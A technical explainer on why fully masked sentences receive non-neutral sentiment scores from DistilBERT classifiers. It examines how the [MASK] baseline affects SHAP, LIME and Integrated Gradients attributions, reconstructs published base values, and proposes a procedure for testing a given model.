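# Masking baselines in transformer text models: why a fully masked sentence can still receive a confident sentiment score

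## What does a word-level explanation compare a sentence with?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks with tens of millions of parameters, and inspecting those parameters doesn't usefully explain why a particular review was classified as negative. Attribution methods try to explain the result by giving each word of the input a number, called its attribution, which is meant to measure how much that word changed the output.

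An attribution method has to compare the model's output on the real sentence with its output on another input from which one word, or every word, is absent. A network built to process sentences has no way to represent a missing word, so many tools put a placeholder in its position. The placeholder is commonly the token [MASK], which BERT-type models learn to fill in during their early training. The reference input that stands for "no information" is called the baseline. If the placeholder is [MASK], the baseline is a fully masked sentence, which is a row of [MASK] tokens between a start marker and an end marker.

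### From a sentence to a probability

The running example is the sentiment model that Hugging Face's software library loads by default. It is a version of DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues introduced in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They used distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. The larger network was BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues published in *BERT* (2018). DistilBERT has six layers and 66 million parameters, compared with twelve layers and 110 million parameters in BERT.

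Turning DistilBERT into a sentiment classifier requires further training on labelled sentences. Here they come from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people rated for sentiment. The original ratings have five grades. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for an explanation library, explains that SST-2 drops the neutral sentences and merges the other four grades into positive and negative. The model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports that the resulting model classifies 91.3% of the SST-2 development set correctly, compared with 92.7% for a full-size BERT.

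Hugging Face's online course chapter *Behind the pipeline* traces two sentences through this model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer. It also adds [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so "I hate this so much!" becomes eight integers, six for the text and two for the markers. For each integer, the network looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token, and combines it with another vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through six layers of attention, an operation that updates the vector at each position using the vectors at all the others. The final vector at [CLS] serves as a summary of the sentence, and a small output layer, the head, turns it into two raw scores, one per class.

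For "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." the raw scores are −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters:

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}+e^{z_{\text{neg}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{pos}}-z_{\text{neg}})}}$$

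The difference is 3.17 here, which gives 96% positive. For "I hate this so much!" it is −7.52, or 0.05% positive. This difference is the log-odds, or logit, of the positive class. (Programmers also call the two raw scores "logits".) A logit of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. The effects of words are easier to add up in logits than in probabilities, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so going from a logit of 3 to one of 5 adds only four percentage points.

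### What the placeholder tokens are for

Before the network is trained on sentiment labels, it is pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, here English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The pretraining task is masked language modelling. In the recipe of Devlin and colleagues, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict them. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with [MASK], swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. For example, "my dog is hairy" may become "my dog is [MASK]". About 12% of the tokens in pretraining are therefore masks, mostly with real words around them. Sanh and colleagues give the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [MASK]", for which BERT ranks "day" and "life" highest. In pretraining, then, [MASK] stands for a missing word that the network has to predict from the context.

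Next, in fine-tuning, the developer replaces the word-predicting output layer with a two-class head and adjusts all the parameters on the labelled sentences. The SST-2 model went through its training set three times. Unlike the pretraining text, these sentences contain no masks. Devlin and colleagues noted this mismatch and mixed random and unchanged tokens into pretraining to reduce it.

Explanation tools sometimes also use two other special tokens, [PAD] and [UNK]. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* defines [PAD] as the token that fills up short sentences so that all inputs in a batch have equal length, and [UNK] as the token that replaces any token not in the vocabulary. Padding comes with an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that makes the attention layers skip the padded positions. The attention mask is unrelated to the [MASK] token, which takes part in attention like any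 ordinary word.

### Four ways to score a word

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 explanation methods can be described by the same three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results as a score for each feature. The first choice is largely independent of the third, so a tool can use masking, or another rule such as deletion, with most of these methods.

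Let N be the set of the n words in a sentence, and let a coalition S be the set of words left visible. Write v(S) for the logit when the words in S stay and [MASK] replaces all the others. Then v(N) is the model's output on the real sentence and v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, is its output on the fully masked one. A two-word review with invented numbers is enough to tell the methods apart:

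| Words left visible | Input between the markers | Logit | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | not bad | 1.5 | 82% |
| "not" | not [MASK] | −0.5 | 38% |
| "bad" | [MASK] bad | −3.0 | 5% |
| none | [MASK] [MASK] | 0 | 50% |

**Leave-one-out** masks one word at a time and records the drop:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 1.5 − (−3.0) = 4.5 and "bad" a score of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. The positive score for "bad" is correct under this method because "bad" raises the logit when "not" is in place. Each masked input contains exactly one mask, so the method never runs a fully masked sentence unless the sentence has only one word.

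**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. They average a word's effect over all the coalitions it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The weights correspond to revealing the words one by one in a random order. In half of the orders, "not" comes first and changes the logit from 0 to −0.5. In the other half, it comes after "bad" and changes the logit from −3.0 to 1.5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, −0.5 and 4.5, which is 2.0. For "bad", the changes are −3.0 and 2.0, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

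The fully masked sentence enters each of these sums, because every word is sometimes the first one revealed. The term v({i}) − v(∅) has weight 1/n. Exact computation needs all 2ⁿ coalitions, about a million for twenty words, so practical tools sample coalitions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP family of methods and showed that a weighted linear regression on coalitions recovers the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight in that regression, so the fitted model must exactly match the output on the fully masked sentence, whatever that output is.

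**LIME** also fits a linear model to the outputs on partly emptied sentences, but with looser constraints. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draw a random number of words to keep, then draw the words, and run the classifier on what is left. The explanation consists of the coefficients of the linear function that best matches these outputs, with more weight on samples close to the original. With an intercept, as Lundberg and Lee write it, the fit is

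$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\Big(f(z')-\phi_0-\sum_i \phi_i z'_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z')=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z')^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if the sample keeps word i and 0 if not, and f(z′) is the classifier's output on the sample. D is a distance (cosine distance for text), and σ sets how fast the weight decreases with distance. A cap on the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

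For a ten-word sentence, the vector of ones and zeros for a sample that keeps nine words is at a cosine distance of about 0.05 from the original's, and the vector for a sample that keeps one word is at about 0.68. Heavily masked sentences therefore get less weight in the fit, but they are still included. The fit can include a fully masked sentence only if the implementation allows zero kept words. Otherwise, the intercept φ₀ is an extrapolation to an input the model never received. Even when all four inputs of the toy review have equal weight, the best-fitting line has coefficients of 2.0 and −0.5 and an intercept of −1.25, while the model's output on the fully masked sentence is 0. On the full sentence, the line gives 0.25 and the model gives 1.5.

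**Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, works on the embeddings instead of the words. It starts from the embeddings x′ of the baseline, moves in a straight line to the embeddings x of the real sentence, and accumulates along the way how sensitive the output F is to each component:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

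Each word's embedding has 768 components, and their attributions are usually added up to get one number for the word. With a mask baseline, every position at the midpoint of the path is halfway between the [MASK] embedding and the embedding of its word, and no token corresponds to such a vector. Because all the positions move from [MASK] to their words together, the method never runs the model on "not [MASK]" or any other partly masked sentence.

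The fully masked sentence is one end of the path. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend starts one step away from the baseline. They also tell developers to check the total of the attributions against F(x) − F(x′), which does require running the model on the baseline.

### Completeness

The property behind this check is completeness:

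$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call nearly the same property local accuracy, and it is known in game theory as efficiency. In the toy review, the Shapley values add up to 2.0 + (−0.5) = 1.5, and the difference in outputs is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Because the baseline is neutral, with a logit of 0, the total equals the model's output, and one can take 2.0 and −0.5 as the two words' contributions to it. The leave-one-out scores add up to 6.5 because they count the interaction between "not" and "bad" twice, once for each word. LIME's attributions are not guaranteed in general to add up to the difference in outputs either.

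Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show two complete methods disagreeing on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, since x₁ is smaller all along the path from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley method gives each variable one half. Although Sundararajan and colleagues invented Integrated Gradients, they thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

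Completeness also does not favour one baseline over another. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) stresses that Integrated Gradients satisfies it for any baseline. A correct sum shows that the program took enough steps along the path, but an arbitrary sentence in place of the masks would pass the same check.

### Two requirements that can conflict

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output on the baseline, f(x′), is near zero. If it is, the attributions divide up the output itself, and the reader can ignore the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score.

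The advice has to be adapted for a sentiment classifier. In the 2017 paper, the output is a number between 0 and 1, and the main example is an object-recognition network, which can give a black image a near-zero score for the class in question. In a two-class model, the probabilities add up to 1, so a near-zero score for "positive" is a confident "negative". The sensible equivalent is an input with a logit near 0, which means an even split between the classes. Such an input is called a neutral baseline, and it fits the paper's earlier remark that a natural baseline is one where the prediction is neutral.

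Sundararajan and colleagues asked that a baseline also "convey a complete absence of signal", because they didn't think a near-zero score was enough. An image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can score zero for "elephant", but it would still be a bad baseline because its own content would show up in the attributions. Absence of signal is much harder to verify than a score, which can be measured in one run of the model.

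A sentence that seems neutral to a person can still get a confident score from the model. The Hugging Face model card gives the example "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", which expresses no opinion. The probability of positive is 0.89 when the country is France and 0.08 when it is Afghanistan, which correspond to logits of about 2.1 and −2.4. SST-2 has no examples labelled neutral, so fine-tuning did not directly train the model to give positive and negative equal probability.

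In Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, an explanation must instead start from the base value E[f(z)], the model's expected output when none of the features are known. Suppose a shop runs an accurate, confident sentiment classifier on reviews, three quarters of which are positive. Its average probability of "positive" will be close to 0.75, so that is the right base value, even though a neutral baseline would be 0.5. Either baseline is valid, but attributions from the neutral one explain why the model favored one side at all, while attributions from the base value explain why this review scored differently from the average one. The two baselines coincide only when the model's average output is neutral.

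Putting [MASK] in every position guarantees neither. Lundberg and Lee allow a single reference input to replace the expectation only as an approximation that assumes independent features and a linear model, and that reference is the average input. Words in a sentence depend on each other, a transformer is far from linear, and the derivation gives no reason to treat [MASK] as the average word. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) sorts Shapley variants by what they take "absent" to mean. It describes those with a fixed reference as needing little computation but "highly sensitive to baseline selection".

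This sensitivity is easy to overlook because Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem, but the theorem takes the function v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP leaves the choice of v open and that the choice has consequences. Two analysts can both correctly compute Shapley values for the same review and get different numbers because one masked the absent words and the other drew replacements from real text.

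*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a medical example to show how a seemingly neutral placeholder can affect a prediction. A blood sugar level of zero is fatal, so if zero stands in for a missing reading, a model that has learned to associate low blood sugar with danger will predict a high risk for that patient. Similarly, a sentiment classifier can give a fully masked sentence a score far from neutral.

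### Testing an explanation by removing words

Removal also serves to grade explanations once a method has produced them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons for their predictions, proposed two measures that have become common. Let r be the rationale, the words an explanation ranks highest, and let m(·)ⱼ be the probability the model gives to the class j it originally predicted. Then

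$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states the convention that a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. This confuses many readers because the word "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. If the rationale for the toy review is "not", comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77 and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44. If the rationale is "bad", comprehensiveness is 0.44 and sufficiency is 0.77, so "not" is the better rationale by both measures.

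Both measures run the model on sentences with some words removed, and the tester has to choose what replaces them. If the replacement is [MASK], a long rationale leaves x∖r almost fully masked, and comprehensiveness then depends heavily on how the model scores a row of masks. Some variants build an empty input into the formula. For example, *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) normalises sufficiency against the value for a sequence of all zeros.

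DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures. Two years earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had been more sceptical of this kind of testing, since a score may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

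## What score does a fully masked sentence receive?

In published runs, the SST-2 version of DistilBERT scores fully masked sentences between 10% and 46% positive, so every score leans negative. Most of these runs come from software documentation meant to demonstrate something else, so they differ in several ways at once, and working out why their scores differ takes some reconstruction.

### Base values in SHAP's documentation

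SHAP is also the name of a software library that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods. With a BERT-type model, the library replaces hidden words with [MASK] and reports the output on the fully masked sentence as the base value. SHAP's *text plot*, a page of the library's documentation, explains the model's output on four IMDb film reviews. The four base values, in logits of the positive class, are −2.17, −0.72, −2.18 and −2.17, which correspond to positive probabilities of about 10%, 33%, 10% and 10%.

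None of these is a neutral baseline, and a logit of −2.17 is about as far from neutral as the score for the model card's sentence about a film made in Afghanistan. The values also differ, which is odd because no words from the reviews remain. The masked inputs can differ only in how many masks they contain and in whatever the program adds around them.

In an older build of the page, SHAP's developers attribute the differences to length. Masking preserves the number of tokens, and they think the model has learned that longer reviews tend to be more positive, which biases its score even when every word is masked. They suggest that treating length as an input feature would give consistent base values, though the library had no such option. The build also introduces a plot of the model's score against the number of masks.

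### Length or padding?

The notebook's code allows another explanation. Its prediction function pads or cuts every input to exactly 500 tokens, including the start and end markers, which leaves 498 places for masks and [PAD] tokens. The function passes no attention mask to the model, so DistilBERT by default attends to every position, including the padding.

SHAP's plots show the number of tokens in each group of words, and these counts add up to 198, 557, 190 and 148 for the four reviews. The program therefore had to cut the second review, which has a base value of −0.72. That review fills all 500 places and has no padding. The other three have 300 or more [PAD] tokens each, and their base values are within 0.02 of each other.

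In this notebook, a longer review always has less padding, so the base values can't distinguish between the two explanations. If SHAP's developers used the same function for their plot, it has the same limitation, because each added mask replaces a [PAD] token.

SHAP's notebook *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* runs the same model without padding. It loads the model through Hugging Face's pipeline, a wrapper that tokenizes the text and does not pad a single input to a fixed length. The notebook applies SHAP to the first 500 characters of some reviews. The base values are −0.25 for an excerpt of about 127 tokens and −0.16 for one of about 105. SHAP's older run of the notebook, on two other excerpts, gives −0.19 for 113 tokens and −0.20 for 116.

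Short inputs matter most for this model because SST-2 consists of single sentences, but few measurements of them have been published. One is in *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a developer's blog post in Chinese about stepping through one of SHAP's demos. The model scores the demo's 11-token sentence, "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", 99.98% positive. It scores a row of 11 masks 33.4% positive, a logit of −0.69. The developer first describes this base value as the average score of the whole dataset, which is close to Lundberg and Lee's definition, but then traces the code and finds that it is the output for the masked input.

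Put together, the published values for this model look like this:

| Masks | [PAD] tokens | Logit | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | none | −0.69 | 33% |
| about 105 | none | −0.16 | 46% |
| 113 | none | −0.19 | 45% |
| 116 | none | −0.20 | 45% |
| about 127 | none | −0.25 | 44% |
| 148 | 350 | −2.17 | 10% |
| 190 | 308 | −2.18 | 10% |
| 198 | 300 | −2.17 | 10% |
| 498 | none | −0.72 | 33% |

The simple version of the length explanation does not fit the unpadded rows. The logit rises between 11 and 105 masks, falls slightly by 127, and is lower still at 498, so the longest input scores about the same as the shortest.

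The padded rows are even harder to explain by length. Going from about 127 masks to 148 lowers the logit by 1.9, while going from 148 to 198 changes it by less than 0.01. Length alone could produce this only if the score dropped steeply within about twenty tokens and then levelled off. Extending the slope of the four pipeline values in a straight line gives an expected logit of about −0.35 at 148 masks, but the observed value is −2.17. A straight line is a crude guide for a transformer, but the gap is large.

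Visible padding is therefore the more likely cause of the three scores near 10%. These runs don't include the same number of masks both with and without padding, so this is an inference from the code and the pattern of values. Length still seems to have some effect, since the unpadded scores range from −0.16 to −0.72.

The pipeline values also need some caution, because the two runs of that notebook gave different results for ordinary text. "I like this movie." gets a logit of 8.91 in the older run and 5.16 in the newer one. With "like" and "this" masked, the logits are 3.72 and 0.60, or 98% and 65% positive. The order of the placeholders also changes. [MASK] scores higher than an ellipsis in the older run (3.72 against 3.21) but much lower in the newer one (0.60 against 4.22). The newer run used an Apple graphics processor, and the software versions probably differed too, but neither notebook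 contains an explanation for the discrepancy. The base values from the two runs are still fairly consistent. Differences of a few hundredths between them mean little, but a gap of almost two logits is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

The practical consequence is the same whichever explanation is right. A developer who copies the prediction function from the first notebook and explains a 150-token review will get a baseline of about 10% positive. One who uses the pipeline on a slightly shorter excerpt will get about 44%. Both can report that they used SHAP with its default mask on the same DistilBERT model.

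### Masks compared with padding

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured how a model's output on a baseline varies with length. They needed a baseline for their variant of Integrated Gradients and compared an input made of [MASK] tokens with one made of [PAD] tokens:

| Maximum length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
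| Output for [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Following the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues, they chose [MASK] because its output is closer to zero. The table shows this at every length, though the difference is only 0.04 at length 1. The mask output is still 0.48 at length 10 and is near zero only for inputs of 25 tokens or more.

It is hard to tell how confident these scores are, because Sinha Roy and Kundu don't name the model, the class or the unit. The model could be any of the seven they worked with: BERT and DistilBERT, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews, and a BERT model for answering questions. Several values are above 1, so the scores can't be probabilities, but at least two other units are possible.

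If the outputs are log-odds between two classes, 1.36 corresponds to a probability of 80% for the unnamed class, 0.48 to 62% and 0.05 to 51%. The mask would then be close to a neutral baseline from length 25 onwards. But if each output is the raw score of one class, the probability can't be calculated without the other class's raw score. For example, raw scores of 0.05 for one class and −2 for the other would give the first a probability of 89%, so an output near zero would not make the baseline neutral.

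The mask outputs roughly match the SST-2 values above, where the logit is 0.69 from zero at 11 masks and 0.16 from zero at about 105. This suggests that very short masked sentences may be less neutral than medium-length ones. The evidence is thin because the table may describe a different model and stops at 100 tokens, well short of SHAP's 498 masks, which score −0.72.

The padding outputs are also somewhat relevant to the SHAP notebook, because they never fall below 0.69. A model that processes [PAD] tokens as text can therefore give an output well away from zero. But the notebook's padding follows a row of masks, and Sinha Roy and Kundu did not test that combination.

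### A classifier that leans the other way

A fully masked sentence does not always score negative. The *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* example in shapiq, another software library for Shapley values, uses a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. The example does not show the masked sentence's score because the program subtracts it from every result so that the empty coalition has a value of 0, but readers can estimate it from the example's two sentences.

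After the subtraction, "I really loved this amazing film" scores 0.472 and "This movie was terrible and boring" scores −1.521. Both sentences have six tokens, so the program subtracted the same number b, the score of six masks, from both. Suppose that raw scores lie between −1 and 1. Then neither sentence can have had a raw score outside that range:

$$0.472 + b \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -1.521 + b \ge -1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.521 \le b \le 0.528$$

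The interval is this narrow because the two sentences' scores are 1.993 apart and the assumed range is only 2 wide. The gap also makes that range plausible, since a confident model should score a clearly positive and a clearly negative sentence near opposite ends. The calculation would not apply if the raw scores were logits.

The example does not define how the program builds its score, so b could correspond to different probabilities. The score could be the probability of positive minus the probability of negative, which equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of positive. In that case p = (1 + b)/2, and the model gives six masks about a 76% probability of being positive, a logit of almost 1.2. Alternatively, the score could be the probability of the winning class, with a minus sign when that class is negative. Then p is b itself, about 52% or 53%, and the model is nearly undecided.

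The second construction would make a nearly neutral baseline look strongly positive. In a two-class model, the winning class always has a probability of at least one half, so the score would jump from −0.5 to 0.5 as p crosses 50%, with no values in between. Six words have 64 coalitions, and if the program's raw score for any of them falls between −0.5 and 0.5, the program does not use this construction.

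On either reading, the IMDb model scores six masks as positive, while every published value for the SST-2 model is on the negative side. Both are DistilBERT models, so [MASK] does not have a fixed sentiment across fine-tuned classifiers. A developer can't assume that one model's masked score applies to another.

### How to test a classifier

Testing a particular model directly takes little work. The following procedure separates the factors that the published runs mix together.

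1. **Run masks without padding.** Build the input from token numbers, so that no text processing can alter it, and vary the number of masks n from 1 up to the model's limit. DistilBERT accepts 512 tokens, which allows 510 masks. In Python, with the SST-2 model and its tokenizer loaded, one measurement is:

```python
ids = [tok.cls_token_id] + n * [tok.mask_token_id] + [tok.sep_token_id]
z = model(torch.tensor([ids])).logits[0]
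logit = (z[1] - z[0]).item()   # positive minus negative
```

It is worth recording both raw scores and their difference, and checking which position belongs to which class. Lengths common in the real data deserve the closest attention.

2. **Add padding.** Pad the same inputs to a fixed length and run them twice, once with an attention mask that hides the padding and once without. The first result should match the unpadded one apart from rounding. The second shows how much visible padding changes the score. For the SST-2 model, 148 masks would be a decisive test: a logit near −2.17 without any padding would refute the padding explanation, and one near −0.35 would support it.

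3. **Check the explanation tool.** Compare these results with the base value that the tool reports for a sentence of the same length. If the two disagree, the tool is preparing its inputs differently, for example by padding them or by merging neighbouring masks into one.

4. **Compare with real text of the same length.** SHAP's account requires that the model score longer reviews as more positive in general. Averaging the logits of real reviews, grouped by length, tests this directly. If the average doesn't rise with length while the masked score does, the model is responding to the masks and has not simply learned something about long reviews. The averages also show how far the masked score is from Lundberg and Lee's base value.

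5. **Mask real sentences in part.** Most coalitions in a Shapley calculation contain some words, and a neutral score for a row of masks does not guarantee that the model ignores masks among them. In the demo with 11 tokens, restoring only the exclamation mark lowers the score from 33% to 27% positive, and restoring "What a" as well raises it to 91%. The second change is reasonable, since people often use "What a ...!" as praise, so a single example can't show whether the model is misreading the masks. A test on many sentences can show whether the predictions shift towards one class as words disappear.

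For this last test, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure based on predicted classes. They remove features at random and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. Let p be the class frequencies on the original inputs and q those on the altered ones. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

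$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts positive for half of the original sentences but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. If the two frequencies are identical, the bias is 0. For text, Sridhar and colleagues replace 0 to 90% of the words, in steps of ten percentage points. They report that the severity of the bias correlates strongly with the share of features removed, so testing at a single rate can miss most of the problem.

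The measure compares the model's predictions on masked sentences with its predictions on the originals, rather than with a neutral score. If the model predicts positive for three quarters of a shop's reviews, a bias of 0 means that it also predicts positive for three quarters of the masked versions. The measure also counts only the winning class, so masked sentences scored 49% and 10% positive both count as negative.

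This becomes a serious limitation at 100% masking, because all sentences of the same length are then identical and the model must put them in one class. If half of the original predictions were positive, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, whether the masked sentences score 49% or 10%. The logits from the first step are therefore the better measure for a fully masked sentence.

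## Why does the classifier not treat a mask as missing information?

[MASK] is an ordinary vocabulary entry with its own embedding, and the network has no rule that makes the output neutral when it appears. The classifier therefore processes a fully masked sentence with the same computations it uses for a film review. The resulting score depends on parameters that were not trained to give such a sentence any particular sentiment.

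### From a row of masks to a score

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_distilbert* shows the steps. For a mask at position i, the first layer computes

$$x_i = \mathrm{LN}(e_{\text{MASK}} + p_i)$$

Here e is the [MASK] embedding, p is the position embedding, and LN is layer normalisation, which standardises the mean and spread of the 768 components and then applies a learned scale and shift. Since e is the same at every position, the masks differ only in p.

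In each of the six attention layers, every position takes in a weighted average of information from all positions. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so [CLS] always takes in something. In a fully masked sentence, that information can come only from the masks, [SEP] and [CLS] itself. If [CLS] weighted all tokens equally, 11 masks would together get 85% of the weight (11/13), and 105 masks would get 98%. Real weights are unequal, but this shows how the number of masks can affect the score even though they are all the same token.

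The head then takes the final vector h at [CLS] and computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \text{logit} = w\cdot u + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, w is the difference between the two classes' weights, and b is the difference between their biases (constants that the layer adds regardless of the input). The logit is 0 only if w·u equals −b, and nothing in the code enforces this. The vector h does not shrink to zero when the input has no content, because layer normalisation rescales it just before the head. Even if h were zero, the logit would be w·ReLU(b₁) + b, which can also take any value.

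Softmax divides the probability between two classes, positive and negative, with no third class for "can't tell". An even split is the closest available output, but a review with equal praise and criticism could get the same one. A score of 50% for a fully masked sentence therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned to treat masks as missing information.

Some classifiers use mean pooling, which gives the head the average of the final vectors at all positions instead of the vector at [CLS]. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) proposes an explanation method that requires a nearly even output across classes on blank and fully masked sequences. Some transformers, specifically those with mean pooling, did not meet this requirement. Pooling is therefore one possible influence, but the SST-2 model uses [CLS] and its masked scores still lean negative.

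### What the two stages of training leave open

Pretraining hides only about 15% of the tokens, so it never includes an input made only of masks. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT through distillation and also trained it to align its internal vectors with BERT's. None of this training uses sentiment labels.

DistilBERT's pretraining also omitted BERT's second task, in which the vector at [CLS] had to predict whether one passage followed another. Devlin and colleagues warn that even with that task, this vector isn't a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. DistilBERT therefore learns to summarise sentiment at [CLS] during fine-tuning, which also trains the head's roughly 592,000 parameters from scratch.

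Fine-tuning minimises

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y\mid x)$$

over the 67,349 examples in the SST-2 training set, where x is a piece of ordinary text and y its label. The score of a fully masked sentence appears nowhere in this sum. Two models could fit the training data equally well while one scored a row of masks 10% positive and the other 90%.

The [MASK] embedding hardly changes during fine-tuning, because a token that never occurs in the input gets no gradient. It may still shrink slightly, since some optimisers shrink all parameters at each step. The layers above it change in ways that help classify real sentences. The score for a fully masked sentence is a side effect of applying those changed layers to an embedding learned for a different task.

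### The single-word thought experiment

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reduce the problem to its simplest case. Suppose a developer trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary, so that every training example is one word with a label. An explanation tool then replaces the word with [MASK]. Whatever the word was, the altered input is the same, and the word's attribution is

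$$a = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{[MASK]})$$

The first term reflects something the model learned from the dictionary, but the second doesn't, because [MASK] was never in the dictionary. Hase and colleagues conclude that "the model prior and other training hyperparameters" largely determine the second term. They use "model prior" to mean, roughly, what the model's design favours before it has learned from the data. The random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples, can also affect the second term.

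As an invented example, suppose two training runs both give "decent" a logit of 1.0, but one gives [MASK] a logit of −0.7 and the other gives it 1.2. The attribution of "decent" is then 1.7 in the first run and −0.2 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. It means that an explanation conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. People who read a word score expect it to show how the model learned to treat that word as evidence, and don't expect it to depend on a random seed.

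This differs from the older worry, shared by Sundararajan and colleagues, that a score may drop only because the altered input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply to a version of that worry from Hooker and colleagues. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one trained model, because the tool replaced the words and the prediction changed. A model trained on masked inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. They think the calculation is sound and the problem is how readers interpret it.

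The thought experiment is convincing about what the labels leave undetermined, but it doesn't show how much the masked score varies in practice. The labelled data still shape every layer that the mask passes through, and all runs start from the same pretrained [MASK] embedding, so different seeds may produce nearly the same masked score. In that case the attribution would be reproducible, though it would still include a quantity that the model never learned from labelled masks.

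### Is [MASK] already familiar from pretraining?

Several researchers defend the mask baseline by pointing to pretraining. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that [MASK] is trained to replace random words, which makes it "ideally as close to one word as to any other". Sinha Roy and Kundu similarly describe its embedding as equally unbiased towards every word in the vocabulary.

A mask embedding equally close to every word's embedding could still have a positive or negative sentiment. If "good" has a logit of 3 and "bad" has −3, a linear model would give the point halfway between their embeddings a logit of 0, but a six-layer transformer can give it almost any value. There is also no reason to expect the positive and negative words in the vocabulary to balance.

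Pretraining also teaches the network to predict the word behind a mask rather than ignore the mask. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that a mask enters the network with no information about its context and must gather some from the other tokens to predict the word. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, cite a finding that BERT guesses the masked word correctly about half the time. In "What a [MASK] movie!", the vector at the mask may therefore come to resemble a guess at the missing adjective, with that adjective's sentiment.

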